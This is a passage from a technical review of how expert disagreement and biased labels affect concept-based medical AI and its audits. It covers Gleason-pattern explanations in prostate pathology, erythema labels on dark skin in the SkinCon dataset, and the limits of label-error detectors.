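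Tushar and Lo (2026), in *Tri-Reader*, apply a similar breakdown to lung nodules. They tested a detection system on 377 nodules from a Portuguese collection and compared its output with the number of radiologists who had marked each one. The system's average detection probability was 0.94 (standard deviation 0.13) for the 32 nodules that all three radiologists had marked, and 0.77 (standard deviation 0.32) for those that only one had marked. Detection also depended strongly on how conspicuous a nodule was. The nodules the system found averaged 6.5 mm across, compared with 4.1 mm for those it missed. Limiting the test set to unanimous nodules would have kept fewer than one in ten and left the system's performance on the small, faint nodules that radiologists also overlook largely unmeasured.

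## Pathologists and the terms used to explain Gleason grades

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape of its glands under the microscope and give each area of tumour a Gleason pattern. In pattern 3, the glands are separate and well formed. In pattern 4, they are fused, poorly formed or full of holes. In pattern 5, the tumour mostly lacks glands and grows in solid clumps, in strands or as single cells. The Gleason score adds the most widespread pattern to the highest one, so it runs from 3 + 3 = 6 to 5 + 5 = 10. Higher scores mean more aggressive cancers.

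An AI model that reports only a grade gives a pathologist little to check. *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2025) presents GleasonXAI, a model built to show the features behind its grade. It works much like a concept bottleneck model. For every pixel, it predicts the probability of benign tissue and of nine concepts, such as "poorly formed glands", then adds up the probabilities of the concepts that belong to each Gleason pattern.

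To train the model, the researchers recruited 54 pathologists from ten countries, with a median of 15 years' experience. Six of them outlined Gleason patterns, one drafted the vocabulary and 47 named the features. The final dataset has 1,015 images of tissue cores (small round samples of tumour), and three pathologists named the features in each.

### Agreement at three levels of detail

The concept vocabulary has three Gleason patterns at the top level, nine "explanations" below them, and about 30 "sub-explanations" at the bottom. The pathologists outlined areas of the image and labelled them with sub-explanations, and the researchers then assigned each label its corresponding explanation and Gleason pattern. For example, a pathologist who chose "glands fused into cords or chains" was also counted as having marked poorly formed glands and pattern 4.

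The table gives Fleiss' kappa for agreement on whether a term applies anywhere in an image, pooled over all images. The figures come from the supplement to Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2024), a preprint of the same article.

| Term | What the pathologist sees | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Pattern 3** | | 0.784 |
| Individual glands | Separate, well-formed glands | 0.710 |
| Compressed glands | Squeezed or angular glands | 0.145 |
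| **Pattern 4** | | 0.684 |
| Poorly formed glands | Fused glands, or glands without clear openings | 0.532 |
| Cribriform glands | Sheets of cells with several punched-out holes | 0.431 |
| Glomeruloid glands | A tuft of cells attached to the gland at one point | 0.329 |
| **Pattern 5** | | 0.786 |
| Groups of tumour cells | Solid clumps | 0.549 |
| Cords | Strands of cells | 0.532 |
| Comedonecrosis | Dead cells in the middle of a clump or gland | 0.347 |
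| Single cells | Scattered cells that form no gland | 0.180 |

The journal article also reports averages over the groups of three pathologists, which are lower, at 0.61 for individual glands and 0.50 for poorly formed glands. Its text swaps the two lowest figures, giving 0.180 for compressed glands and 0.145 for single cells, but agreement on both terms is poor either way.

GleasonXAI also has to learn where each feature is, so Mittmann and colleagues counted how often the three pathologists gave the same pixel the same label.

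| Level of vocabulary | All three agree | Two agree | No majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gleason patterns | 61.30% | 36.23% | 2.46% |
| Explanations | 45.35% | 41.07% | 13.59% |
| Sub-explanations | 29.96% | 37.80% | 32.24% |

The share of pixels with a unique majority label falls from 97.54% for patterns to 86.41% for explanations and 67.76% for sub-explanations. Some of this fall was inevitable, because two pathologists who choose the same sub-explanation must also agree on the explanation and the pattern. Merging terms therefore can't lower raw agreement, and a vocabulary with a single term would produce perfect agreement but be useless to an auditor. The percentages also include tissue that the pathologists left unmarked, which counts as benign.

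In 65% of the pixels with no majority explanation, one pathologist had labelled the tissue benign, and the other two had usually chosen different explanations from the same Gleason pattern. Mittmann and colleagues attribute part of this to where each pathologist drew the edge of an area, so some of these pixels don't reflect a dispute about what the tissue is.

The sub-explanations also overlap, as some chest X-ray labels do. A gland can be large, with a ragged edge and a slit-like opening, and three pathologists who each pick a different one of these terms count as disagreeing completely. The list also includes glands lying "very closely together" under pattern 3 (kappa 0.02) and glands "very close together" under pattern 4 (kappa 0.03).

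### Annotators who had seen the grade

Between one and six pathologists graded each core before other pathologists named its features. These annotators received the core with the area of one Gleason pattern outlined and were asked to explain that pattern. They could choose terms from a different pattern if they disagreed with the grade, but an annotator who was undecided between patterns 3 and 4 had an obvious reason to accept the grade already given.

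This probably raised agreement on the patterns. In *Inter-observer variability of cribriform architecture and percent Gleason pattern 4* (van der Slot, Hollemans and colleagues, 2020), six pathologists in Rotterdam each graded 80 slides from surgically removed prostates. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.626 for the grade group, a five-step summary of the Gleason score, with the top two steps merged. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* puts typical agreement on Gleason scores at 0.4 to 0.5 among general pathologists and 0.6 to 0.7 among specialists. The GleasonXAI figures of 0.68 to 0.79 are higher, but the comparison is loose because grading a whole slide differs from finding a pattern in a small core.

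The outlines may also have raised agreement on the explanations. Pattern 3 has only two explanations, and individual glands are much the more common. In four of the 14 groups of pathologists, kappa for individual glands is identical to kappa for pattern 3 to three decimal places. These groups seem to have marked individual glands whenever they accepted pattern 3, so their agreement on the term is weak evidence that they would have recognised such glands without the outline. The low agreement on single cells and compressed glands is harder to attribute to the outlines, since the pathologists disagreed about these terms even when they were shown the grade.

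### Merging terms

Mittmann and colleagues trained GleasonXAI on the nine explanations. The pathologists applied the sub-explanations too inconsistently, with kappa below 0.2 for 20 of the 29 they used, and many were too rare for a model to learn. A model trained on the three patterns alone would have predicted them without explanations.

Pathologists have simplified their own vocabulary for similar reasons. They no longer assign Gleason patterns 1 and 2 to needle biopsies, and *Grading of prostatic adenocarcinoma* cites poor reproducibility and poor correlation with the grade found after surgery as reasons. Guidelines from 2005 put small, smooth cribriform nodules in pattern 3 and large or irregular ones in pattern 4. Pathologists disagreed about which nodules belonged in each pattern, and they now count all cribriform growth as pattern 4. *Distinct Adverse Clinical Outcomes of Small and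 Large Cribriform Patterns* describes this change as an attempt to improve agreement among pathologists, but the study separates small from large again to compare patient outcomes. Researchers can only do that if they still have the slides or the finer labels.

An audit that uses the merged term loses the same kind of detail. Suppose a model misses 30% of fused glands and 6% of other poorly formed glands, and the two are equally common. The audit would report that the model misses 18% of poorly formed glands. That figure is correct, but it matches neither group's miss rate and gives the developers no reason to look at fused glands.

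A concept can still be useful when experts often disagree about where it applies. Van der Slot and colleagues asked their six pathologists whether each slide showed cribriform or intraductal growth (tumour spreading inside the ducts). All six gave the same answer on only half of the slides, and alpha was 0.507. But for every pathologist, signs of the cancer returned more often in patients whose slides that pathologist had marked "present" (31% to 52%, depending on the pathologist) than in those marked "absent" (15% to 22%).

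Agreement was slightly higher, at 0.551, on how much of the tumour was pattern 4. But recurrence rose steadily with that amount in only two of the six pathologists' assessments. Only 20 patients had a recurrence, and the analysis of pattern 4 didn't account for pattern 5, so the comparison is far from conclusive. Still, choosing between the two concepts by alpha would have kept the one with the less clear link to recurrence.

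Developers also merge concepts for reasons unrelated to disagreement. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2024), in *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays*, reduced 28 concepts to 6. Their stated reasons were duplicates, such as "nodular opacity" and "nodular opacities", a shortage of examples and poor predictions. One radiologist had picked the 28 phrases from written reports, and a single expert also produced the 6 groups. Each X-ray came with only one report, so the data couldn't have revealed disagreement. The model's top-ranked concept was correct for 27.3% of X-rays before the merger and 97.1% afterwards.

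Part of that improvement came from the merger making the test easier. Half of the X-rays were healthy, and the merger combined four ways of saying so, including "normal" and "lungs clear", into one concept. The new groups also mix appearances with diagnoses. "Mass" now includes the phrases "lung cancer" and "carcinoma", so an explanation that uses "mass" to account for a cancer prediction is partly circular. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025), a follow-up that covers more diseases, again used phrases grouped by a radiologist "to reduce sparsity and redundancy".

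### Training on soft labels

Even with nine explanations to choose from, the three pathologists often chose different ones for the same pixel. Mittmann and colleagues therefore trained GleasonXAI on soft labels, which record the share of pathologists who chose each explanation. If two pathologists label a pixel "cribriform" and the third labels it "poorly formed", the soft label is two-thirds "cribriform" and one-third "poorly formed".

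| Term | Soft label | Majority label | Model's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cribriform glands | 0.67 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Poorly formed glands | 0.33 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Everything else | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

A common way to train such a model is to minimise the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −Σ yₖ ln pₖ

where yₖ is the label for term k and pₖ is the model's probability for it. With the soft label, the loss is −(0.67 × ln 0.50 + 0.33 × ln 0.30) = 0.86. With the majority label it is −ln 0.50 = 0.69. The two losses aren't comparable as scores, but they change the model in different ways. Each training step pushes the model's score for a term up or down in proportion to yₖ − pₖ. The soft label pushes "cribriform" up (0.67 − 0.50 = 0.17) and "poorly formed" up slightly (0.33 − 0.30 = 0.03). The majority label pushes "cribriform" up three times as hard (0.50) and "poorly formed" down (−0.30), as if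 the third pathologist had made a mistake.

If all three pathologists choose different terms for a pixel, each term gets a soft label of 0.33 and none has a majority. A model trained on majority labels therefore has to skip the 13.59% of pixels without a majority.

### How much soft labels helped

The researchers scored their models with Dice, which measures the overlap between the areas marked by the model and by the reference label. It is agreement on positives, calculated over pixels. If the model marks 100 pixels as pattern 4, the reference marks 80 and they share 60, Dice is 2 × 60 / (100 + 80) = 0.67. Macro Dice averages the scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

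The article's most striking comparison is between two models that learned the nine explanations with cross-entropy loss. Scored on Gleason patterns, the model trained on soft labels had a macro Dice of 0.625, and the one trained on majority labels had 0.168. For context, the four models below are from the preprint's supplement. All of them learned the explanations, and "Dice loss" means that training directly maximised the overlap that Dice measures.

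| Labels | Loss | Macro Dice on explanations | Macro Dice on patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft | Cross-entropy | 0.348 | 0.625 |
| Majority | Cross-entropy | 0.314 | 0.168 |
| Soft | Dice loss, adapted to soft labels | 0.367 | 0.711 |
| Majority | Dice loss | 0.358 | 0.610 |

The 0.168 is an outlier. With a different loss, majority labels reached 0.610, and on the explanations soft labels led by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap was also small when Mittmann and colleagues trained models directly on the patterns with cross-entropy, at 0.733 against 0.722. They attribute this to the fact that pathologists agreed more on patterns, which makes most soft labels nearly identical to the majority labels.

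A score of 0.168 is also close to what a model would get by giving every pixel the same label. With four classes (benign tissue and three patterns), such a model scores zero on three of them, and if its label is right for 36% of pixels, its macro Dice is 0.13. The low score is odd too, because a pixel with the right explanation should normally get the right pattern. Pooled over all classes, the other three models in the table scored at least as well on patterns as on explanations, while the model trained on majority labels with cross-entropy scored 0.613 on explanations and 0.369 on patterns. Something specific to that combination seems to have gone wrong, so the result is a poor guide to how much majority labels usually lower scores.

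The results suggest that soft labels helped modestly. Even the gap between 0.711 and 0.610 is uncertain, because the researchers trained each model only three times and the majority-label scores had a standard deviation of 0.112.

The article's main claim, that the explanations did not reduce accuracy, also depends on which model GleasonXAI is compared with. GleasonXAI had a pooled Dice of 0.713 on the patterns, against 0.691 for a model trained directly on patterns with the same loss. But the best of the directly trained models, which used soft labels and cross-entropy, reached 0.736. Many hospitals might accept a Dice about 0.02 lower in exchange for explanations.

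A finer vocabulary would have made the explanations less accurate. Models trained on the sub-explanations never exceeded a macro Dice of 0.16 when scored on those terms, but one of them, trained on all three levels at once, reached 0.681 on the Gleason patterns. That model would have given pathologists a reasonable grade with a detailed but mostly unreliable explanation.

### How comedonecrosis disappears

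Majority voting distorts rare concepts the most. For comedonecrosis, single cells, glomeruloid glands and compressed glands, between 88% and 95% of the pixels marked with the term were marked by only one pathologist, so a majority vote deletes the term from all of those pixels. Suppose each of three pathologists independently has a 10% chance of marking comedonecrosis in a certain kind of tissue. The soft labels will average 10%, but two or more of the pathologists will mark it only 2.8% of the time.

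The loss matters because comedonecrosis is one of the findings that pathologists use to judge a patient's risk. GleasonXAI, which learned from soft labels, assigned it some probability but never enough to make it the most likely term, so the model never predicted it when the researchers scored it against majority labels. The model mostly confused comedonecrosis with other pattern 5 terms, so the grade could still be right. An audit of grades alone would not reveal that the finding was missing.

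The pathologists may have disagreed less about comedonecrosis than these numbers suggest. Comedonecrosis consists of dead cells inside a larger structure. On 55% of the pixels that someone labelled comedonecrosis, at least one pathologist had marked a solid group of tumour cells. One pathologist may outline the dead centre while another outlines the whole clump, and both can be right. But the data format allows each pathologist only one label per pixel, and where two of a pathologist's outlines overlap, the later one generally replaces the earlier. A soft label can therefore show disagreement between pathologists who would have agreed that both terms apply.

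Both the score and the coloured map that a pathologist would see keep only the most likely term for each pixel, which adds to the problem. Suppose two of three pathologists mark a pixel as a solid group and one marks comedonecrosis. A model that predicts exactly 0.67 and 0.33 has reproduced their opinions, but the score and map keep only "solid group". Mittmann and colleagues call this a "blind-spot" in research on soft labels and suggest showing every term whose probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, the map would show both terms.

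A newer system treats the terms separately, so a small patch of tissue can score highly for both comedonecrosis and solid groups. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) used the GleasonXAI labels to name features inside a different grading model. They broke the model's internal description of each patch into 2,048 features, of which about 48 are active at a time, then looked for features that predict what share of the three pathologists marked each term.

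Comedonecrosis was still the weakest of the six terms the researchers mapped. They measured the chance that a patch with the feature scores higher than one without it; guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.719 for comedonecrosis, compared with 0.943 for solid groups and 0.949 for cords. When they repeated the training, the result for comedonecrosis varied between 0.719 and 0.860, while the other five changed by less than 0.01. They made no maps for three of the nine terms (compressed glands, glomeruloid glands and single cells) because two pathologists had too rarely marked the same patch.

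The missing terms limit what an audit of this model can find. Zafeiriou and colleagues tested which features the grade depends on by setting them to zero and counting how many predictions disappeared. Removing the comedonecrosis features eliminated 65% of pattern 5 predictions, but most of those features also belong to cords, so the test can't separate the model's reliance on comedonecrosis from its reliance on cords. For pattern 4, removing all the named features eliminated only 49% of predictions, compared with 98% for pattern 3 and 90% for pattern 5. Zafeiriou and colleagues note that pattern 4 is the broadest and that glomeruloid glands have no named features. An auditor can see that about half of the pattern 4 predictions remain when only unnamed features are left, but not how many of them depend on glomeruloid glands.

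## Dermatologists and redness on dark skin

Dermatologists may all fail to record redness on dark skin. Comparing their labels would then reveal no disagreement, whereas the pathologists' separate labels showed that they disagreed about comedonecrosis.

The medical term for this redness is erythema, a colour change caused by increased blood flow in the skin's small vessels. Skin Health Info, a public website of the British Association of Dermatologists, calls the word "redness" misleading because erythema can also look pink or purple, or only slightly darken the skin. It is easy to miss on black or brown skin. A dermatologist who suspects it can compare the area with unaffected skin nearby. They can also feel for heat and swelling, which someone labelling a photograph can't do.

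Bissonnette, Jankicevic and colleagues (2023), in *Ethnicity, Race and Skin Color*, review two studies by one research group on how well assessors agree about the severity of eczema. In one, five experienced assessors scored 25 patients in person, 14 of whom had darker skin, and their agreement was good to excellent. In the other, which used photographs, agreement was poor for highly pigmented patients. The scores combine several signs, so the difference in agreement isn't specific to erythema (redness). Bissonnette and colleagues also report that some investigators raise the erythema grade by one level for heavily pigmented skin, while others don't.

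Examining patients in person doesn't entirely remove the problem. Ben‐Gashir, Seed and Hay found in 2002 that, after adjustment for erythema score, the odds of severe eczema were about six times as high for Black children as for white children (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 18.1). The same erythema score seems to have indicated worse disease in a Black child than in a white child. *Diagnostic Disparities in Erythema Visibility* adds that clinical trials can exclude patients whose disease looks milder than it is.

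### SkinCon and its agreement figures

SkinCon is a public collection of photographs that dermatologists labelled for 48 concepts, such as "papule" (a small raised bump), "scale" and "erythema". It contains 3,230 images from Fitzpatrick17k, which draws on two online atlases of skin disease, and 656 from Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI). *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) extends the vocabulary to other data by mapping four collections with 20,411 records onto the same 48 concepts.

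SkinCon's creators reported agreement of 97.6% in one validation round and 94% in another. How reassuring that is depends on what each percentage counts. The Fitzpatrick17k images have an average of only 3.11 concepts each, according to Huang, Li and Lin (2026), in *DermKG*. If the 94% covers all 48 labels, a person who marked nothing at all would reach

(48 − 3.11) / 48 = 93.5%

Suppose two dermatologists each mark an average of 3.11 concepts per image. At 94% agreement over all 48 labels, they differ on 2.88 labels per image, and each marks only 54% of the concepts the other marked. At 97.6% agreement, they differ on 1.15 labels per image, and each marks 81% of the concepts the other marked. The reported figures would be much stronger evidence if they counted only concepts that someone had marked, or whole images on which every label matched.

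Neither figure could reveal a problem confined to one concept and one group of patients. Of the 3,230 images, 424 show dark skin. If two dermatologists disagreed about erythema on all 424, agreement over all 48 labels would fall by only 0.3 percentage points, and it wouldn't fall at all if both overlooked the erythema.

### Comparing labels within the same disease

In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for such a problem in the Fitzpatrick17k part of SkinCon. Nearly every image there has a Fitzpatrick skin type, from a six-step scale originally based on how skin reacts to the sun. They called types I and II light and types V and VI dark. After they removed near-duplicates, 2,217 images remained, including 1,176 of light skin and 242 of dark skin.

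Simply comparing how often dermatologists marked erythema in the two groups could mislead. If the light-skin photographs showed more eczema and the dark-skin ones more vitiligo, which causes pale patches, erythema would be rarer in the second group even with perfect labels. Li and colleagues therefore compared images of the same disease, using a logistic regression for each concept:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α_d + βD

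P is the probability that the concept is labelled "present", and P / (1 − P) is the odds. Each disease d has its own starting level α_d, which can be high for a disease that usually causes erythema. D is 1 for dark skin and 0 for light skin. The odds ratio, e^β, is the odds on dark skin divided by the odds on light skin for the same disease, and a value of 1 means no difference. The analysis includes a disease only if it has at least ten light-skin and dark-skin images in total, and those images include both skin tones and both answers.

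The table gives the odds ratios for dark skin compared with light skin. Fitzpatrick17k has two sets of skin-type labels, from the companies Scale AI and Centaur Labs, and Li and colleagues checked both.

| Images and source of skin types | Erythema | Hyperpigmentation | Hypopigmentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicates removed, Scale AI | 0.17 | 6.19 | 4.50 |
| All images, Scale AI | 0.16 | 5.57 | 3.55 |
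| Duplicates removed, Centaur Labs | 0.14 | 9.93 | 6.28 |
| All images, Centaur Labs | 0.15 | 8.03 | 4.23 |

An odds ratio of 0.17 means a large difference in how often dermatologists mark erythema. If they mark it in 80% of light-skin photographs of a disease, the odds are 4. Multiplying by 0.17 gives odds of 0.68, or 40% of dark-skin photographs. For hyperpigmentation (darkened skin), a rate of 10% on light skin would become 41% on dark skin.

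None of the 12 confidence intervals includes 1, and the main interval for erythema runs from 0.08 to 0.23. Papule and scale, which don't depend on colour, showed no clear difference between skin tones, so the labellers don't seem to have marked every kind of concept less often on dark skin.

### Missed signs and real differences

The odds ratios show that the labels differ, but not which images are mislabelled. Poor visibility is the most plausible reason for the erythema result. However, photographs of the same disease can also differ in stage, treatment, body part or lighting, and some of these may vary with skin tone.

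Differences between skin tones in pigment changes are more likely to be real. Li and colleagues point out that darker skin more often darkens after inflammation, and Bissonnette and colleagues say that pigment changes are often the main feature of eczema on darker skin. These changes are also more noticeable on darker skin, and dermatologists expect them there. An auditor who treated every difference between skin tones as an error would remove some medical information.

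SkinCon's vocabulary could also connect the two patterns, because it has separate concepts for "purple" and "brown (hyperpigmentation)". A dermatologist who sees inflamed skin that looks purple or slightly darker might choose one of those instead of "erythema". That one mistake would remove an erythema label and add a pigment label. The odds ratios don't measure how often this happened.

To look for missed erythema, Li and colleagues compared the labels with captions by other dermatologists. The captions came from SkinCAP, which *SkinCaRe* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes as 4,000 captioned photographs from the same two collections. Four board-certified dermatologists in China wrote the captions. A second dermatologist reviewed each one, and a third settled disagreements. Li and colleagues searched an English version of the captions for words such as "erythematous", "red" and "violaceous",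 ignoring negated mentions such as "no erythema".

Of the 643 captioned images that SkinCon labels as lacking erythema, 188 (29%) have captions that mention it. These are contested cases, but the captions aren't necessarily right. For instance, a dermatologist might call a lesion red because it has bled, without meaning that it shows erythema.

If labellers overlook erythema more often on dark skin, then among images labelled "absent", captions should mention it more often for dark skin than for light skin. But the rates are almost the same, at 37 of 121 dark-skin images (31%) and 83 of 273 light-skin images (30%). Li and colleagues also calculated an odds ratio of 0.93 within diseases, with an interval from 0.16 to 1.81. That estimate uses only 109 images across seven diseases, so it neither confirms nor rules out that omissions cause the difference.

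The captions are also a weak test of this explanation because the dermatologists who wrote them had the same photographs and no other medical information. If erythema was invisible in a photograph, both groups probably missed it, so the image would be among the 455 without a mention of erythema, not the 188 contested cases.

Wermelinger and colleagues, who also extracted concepts from captions, warn that this approach tends to treat unmentioned features as absent. The SkinCAP dermatologists had to describe the affected area in their own words and were not asked specifically about erythema. Many also named a diagnosis, so they may have mentioned erythema because they expected it with that disease.

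### A model that learns the omission

Li and colleagues next trained a variant of the concept bottleneck model that also estimates how much evidence supports each concept. They split the images into five parts and predicted the concepts in each part with a model trained on the other four. Although the model never received the skin type, its predictions had an odds ratio of 0.25 for erythema on dark skin compared with light skin (interval 0.17 to 0.32).

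This seems weaker than the 0.17 in the labels, but the two aren't quite comparable because the model gives probabilities and the labels are yes or no. Li and colleagues turned the probabilities into yes-or-no answers, choosing the threshold so that the model marked each concept as often as the dermatologists had. The odds ratios were then 0.17 for erythema, 8.94 for hyperpigmentation and 4.37 for hypopigmentation. The model had learned the whole pattern from the photographs, possibly by using skin colour itself.

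An audit that scores such a model against labels with the same omissions can't reveal the fault. Suppose 100 photographs of dark skin all show erythema, clearly in 50 and faintly in 50, and dermatologists mark only the clear cases. A model trained on similar labels finds 90% of the clear cases and 10% of the faint ones. In 100 photographs of light skin, erythema is clear in 90 and faint in 10, and the model finds clear and faint cases at the same rates as on dark skin.

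| | Dark skin | Light skin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erythema present | 100 | 100 |
| Labelled "present" | 50 | 90 |
| Labelled cases the model misses | 5 of 50 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| All cases the model misses | 50 of 100 (50%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

In the audit, the model would appear to miss 10% of erythema on both skin tones, when it actually misses 50% on dark skin and 18% on light skin. A clinician who intervenes on the predicted concept using only the same photograph may miss the erythema too.

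A missing erythema label also removes much of an image's description, since each image has only about three concepts. Huang and colleagues found that 11.1% of the Fitzpatrick17k images are labeled only "plaque" and "erythema". Without "erythema", such an image is labeled only "plaque", a broad raised patch that occurs in many diseases. Pigment labels also matter. When Wermelinger and colleagues predicted broad types of skin disease from the 48 concepts, removing "brown (hyperpigmentation)" reduced accuracy more than removing any other concept, although each effect was small.

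### Three ways to look for wrong labels

Auditors rarely have time to recheck every label, so they use software that picks out the suspicious ones. Li and colleagues tested three signals that such detectors use:

- Confident learning trains a model without the image in question and checks how probable it finds the existing label. If p is the predicted probability of erythema, the score for an "absent" label is 1 − p, and a low score is suspicious.
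- Area under the margin follows the predictions during training. For an "absent" label, the margin at each step is 1 − 2p, which is positive when the model favours "absent" and negative when it favours "present". A low average is suspicious, because models often take longer to fit a wrong label.
- Evidential uncertainty measures how little evidence the model has for its prediction. The model produces two numbers, a for "present" and b for "absent", with p = a / (a + b). The uncertainty is 2 / (a + b), and a high value is suspicious.

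Two hypothetical photographs both show erythema but are labelled "absent". The first shows clear erythema on light skin, which the labeller missed because they were rushing. The second shows faint erythema on dark skin, and the model has learned from many similar images to predict "absent".

| | Clear, light skin | Faint, dark skin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence for "present" and "absent" (a, b) | 8, 2 | 3, 17 |
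| Predicted probability of erythema | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Confident-learning score for "absent" | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Margin for "absent" at the end of training | −0.60 | 0.70 |
| Evidential uncertainty | 0.20 | 0.10 |

All three signals make the second label look safer than the first. Confident learning and the margin catch a wrong label only if the model's prediction differs from it, and here the prediction matches. Evidential uncertainty doesn't use the label, so it will be low if the model has plenty of misleading evidence.

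*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how common signals of wrong labels fade once a model has memorised individual errors. Confident learning avoids this by checking each label with a model that was not trained on that image. But if labellers regularly miss faint erythema on dark skin, the model can still learn the omission from the other images.

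### Worse than knowing the disease

Li and colleagues then tested how well each signal could pick out the 188 images with a contradicting caption. They measured this with the AUC, which here is the chance that an image with such a caption looks more suspicious than an image without one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

They also included a baseline that doesn't use the photograph and ranks each image by how often SkinCon labels erythema in that disease. For example, if 90% of psoriasis images have the label, a psoriasis image without it is suspicious.

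| | All images | Dark skin | Light skin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Captions mentioning erythema | 188 of 643 | 37 of 121 | 83 of 273 |
| Disease only | 0.723 | 0.618 | 0.760 |
| Area under the margin | 0.646 | 0.517 | 0.660 |
| Confident learning | 0.633 | 0.474 | 0.660 |
| Evidential uncertainty | 0.483 | 0.455 | 0.486 |

All three signals did worse than the baseline, and the intervals for the differences excluded zero in each of three training runs. On dark skin, none was much better than guessing, although that group was small and some of its intervals included zero.

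This fits the idea that the model learned the omissions, but there are other possible explanations. The signals also trailed the baseline on light skin, where faint erythema can be missed too. And the comparison may favour the baseline, since dermatologists who recognised a disease may have mentioned erythema because they expected it. The result is still a useful warning, because an AUC of 0.65 might look like modest success if nobody had checked how much the disease alone could explain.

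Detectors miss many errors even in easier material. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares confident learning with a human review of 40,000 document pages. The review found that 11.8% of labels were wrong or doubtful, while confident learning estimated between 2.0% and 6.0%, depending on the model. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) reports that confident learning also leaves many wrong labels undetected in medical imaging. Li, Fan and colleagues developed a detector that works much better on memorised errors. In one test, however, it found only 11% to 18% of wrong labels on images where fewer than 90% of annotators chose the true class, compared with 39% on the other images.

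### Corrections that would widen the gap

Confident learning can also produce a list of labels to change. Li and colleagues ran a standard version on all 22 concepts with more than 50 positive examples. It flagged erythema labels 1.33 to 1.53 times as often on dark skin as on light skin, depending on the training run, but the difference was never significant. An auditor looking for the concepts with the largest differences would have overlooked erythema.

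The overall rate combines two opposite effects. On dark skin, the software flagged "present" labels for erythema about three to four times as often as on light skin, but "absent" labels only about half as often. Each flag is a suggestion to reverse the label, so an auditor who accepted every flag would delete erythema more readily on dark skin and add it less readily. If dermatologists had overlooked erythema on dark skin, the labels would need the opposite correction. Auditors who use such software should count the two kinds of flag separately for each skin tone.

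### Where the shrinkage formula fails

The earlier formula, measured gap = (PPV + NPV − 1) × true gap, assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to the model's mistakes. This assumption fails when erythema is faint, because both the dermatologist and the model are likely to miss it. Suppose a model diagnoses skin disease from photographs of dark skin, and biopsies show when it is wrong.

| | Photographs | Label for erythema | Wrong diagnoses |
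| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear erythema | 50 | Present | 10% |
| Faint erythema | 50 | Absent | 40% |
| No erythema | 100 | Absent | 10% |

The true error rate is 25% with erythema and 10% without it, a gap of 15 points. Every "present" label is right, so PPV is 1. Of the 150 "absent" labels, 100 are right, so NPV is 0.67. The formula predicts a measured gap of 0.67 × 15 = 10 points.

The audit would find an error rate of 10% among images labelled "present" and 20% among those labelled "absent". The measured gap is minus 10 points, so the model seems to do worse where erythema is absent. Dividing by 0.67 to undo the shrinkage would give minus 15 points, when the true gap is plus 15.

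Confident learning relies on a similar assumption, that the chance of a labelling error depends only on whether the concept is truly present. In the example, erythema is present in the first two rows, but only the faint cases are mislabelled.

A single correction for all patients would be wrong even if the labelling errors were unrelated to the model's mistakes within each skin tone. If only 10 of 100 erythema cases on light skin were faint and mislabelled, and another 100 photographs of light skin had no erythema, the NPV for light skin would be 100/110, or 0.91. The same true gap would then appear a third smaller on dark skin but only a tenth smaller on light skin.

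### Checking the labels for each group

Fairness audits usually compare a model's performance across groups, but *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) warns that errors in the test labels make such comparisons unreliable. Li and colleagues suggest checking the labels first, by reporting the odds ratio within diseases for every concept and skin tone. This requires no new labels and can show auditors where to look. Erythema may not be the only concept that needs this check. SkinCon also has labels for scratch marks and thickened skin, and Bissonnette and colleagues report that in eczema on darker skin, scratch marks are often harder to see and thickened skin is usually more obvious.

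More images would help, and the DDI part of SkinCon, which Li and colleagues haven't yet analysed, has 207 images of skin types V and VI, nearly as many as the 242 in their main analysis. Li and colleagues also recommend that labelling instructions describe how erythema looks on dark skin, where it is often violet or dusky. This could help when labellers see the colour change but don't recognise it as erythema, though not when the photograph doesn't show the change.

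For those cases, auditors need information from outside the photograph, such as an in-person examination or a skin measurement. In *Quantifying Erythema and Skin Tone Variation in Cutaneous Rashes*, Aoki, Wong and colleagues (2026) used a handheld device that estimates erythema from reflected light. In 44 patients, readings were higher on the rash than on unaffected skin of the inner arm. The researchers also reported higher erythema in people with darker skin.

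The device isn't yet an independent standard for dark skin. On the unaffected arm, erythema readings also rose with the amount of melanin (correlation 0.52), so some of what the device records as erythema may be pigment. Only one of the 44 patients had the darkest skin type.

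## Dermatologists naming what skin-cancer classifiers rely on

SkinCon's dermatologists labelled photographs, and auditors could then compare those labels with a model's output. Dermatologists can also watch how a model's output changes and name the cause themselves. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) reports an early full audit of this kind. The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), and DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), contains a revised account with further results.

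The researchers audited five classifiers that tell melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection were smartphone apps, DeepDerm and ModelDerm came from academic research, and SIIM-ISIC was a smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition. They ran all five on ordinary clinical photographs and on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers.

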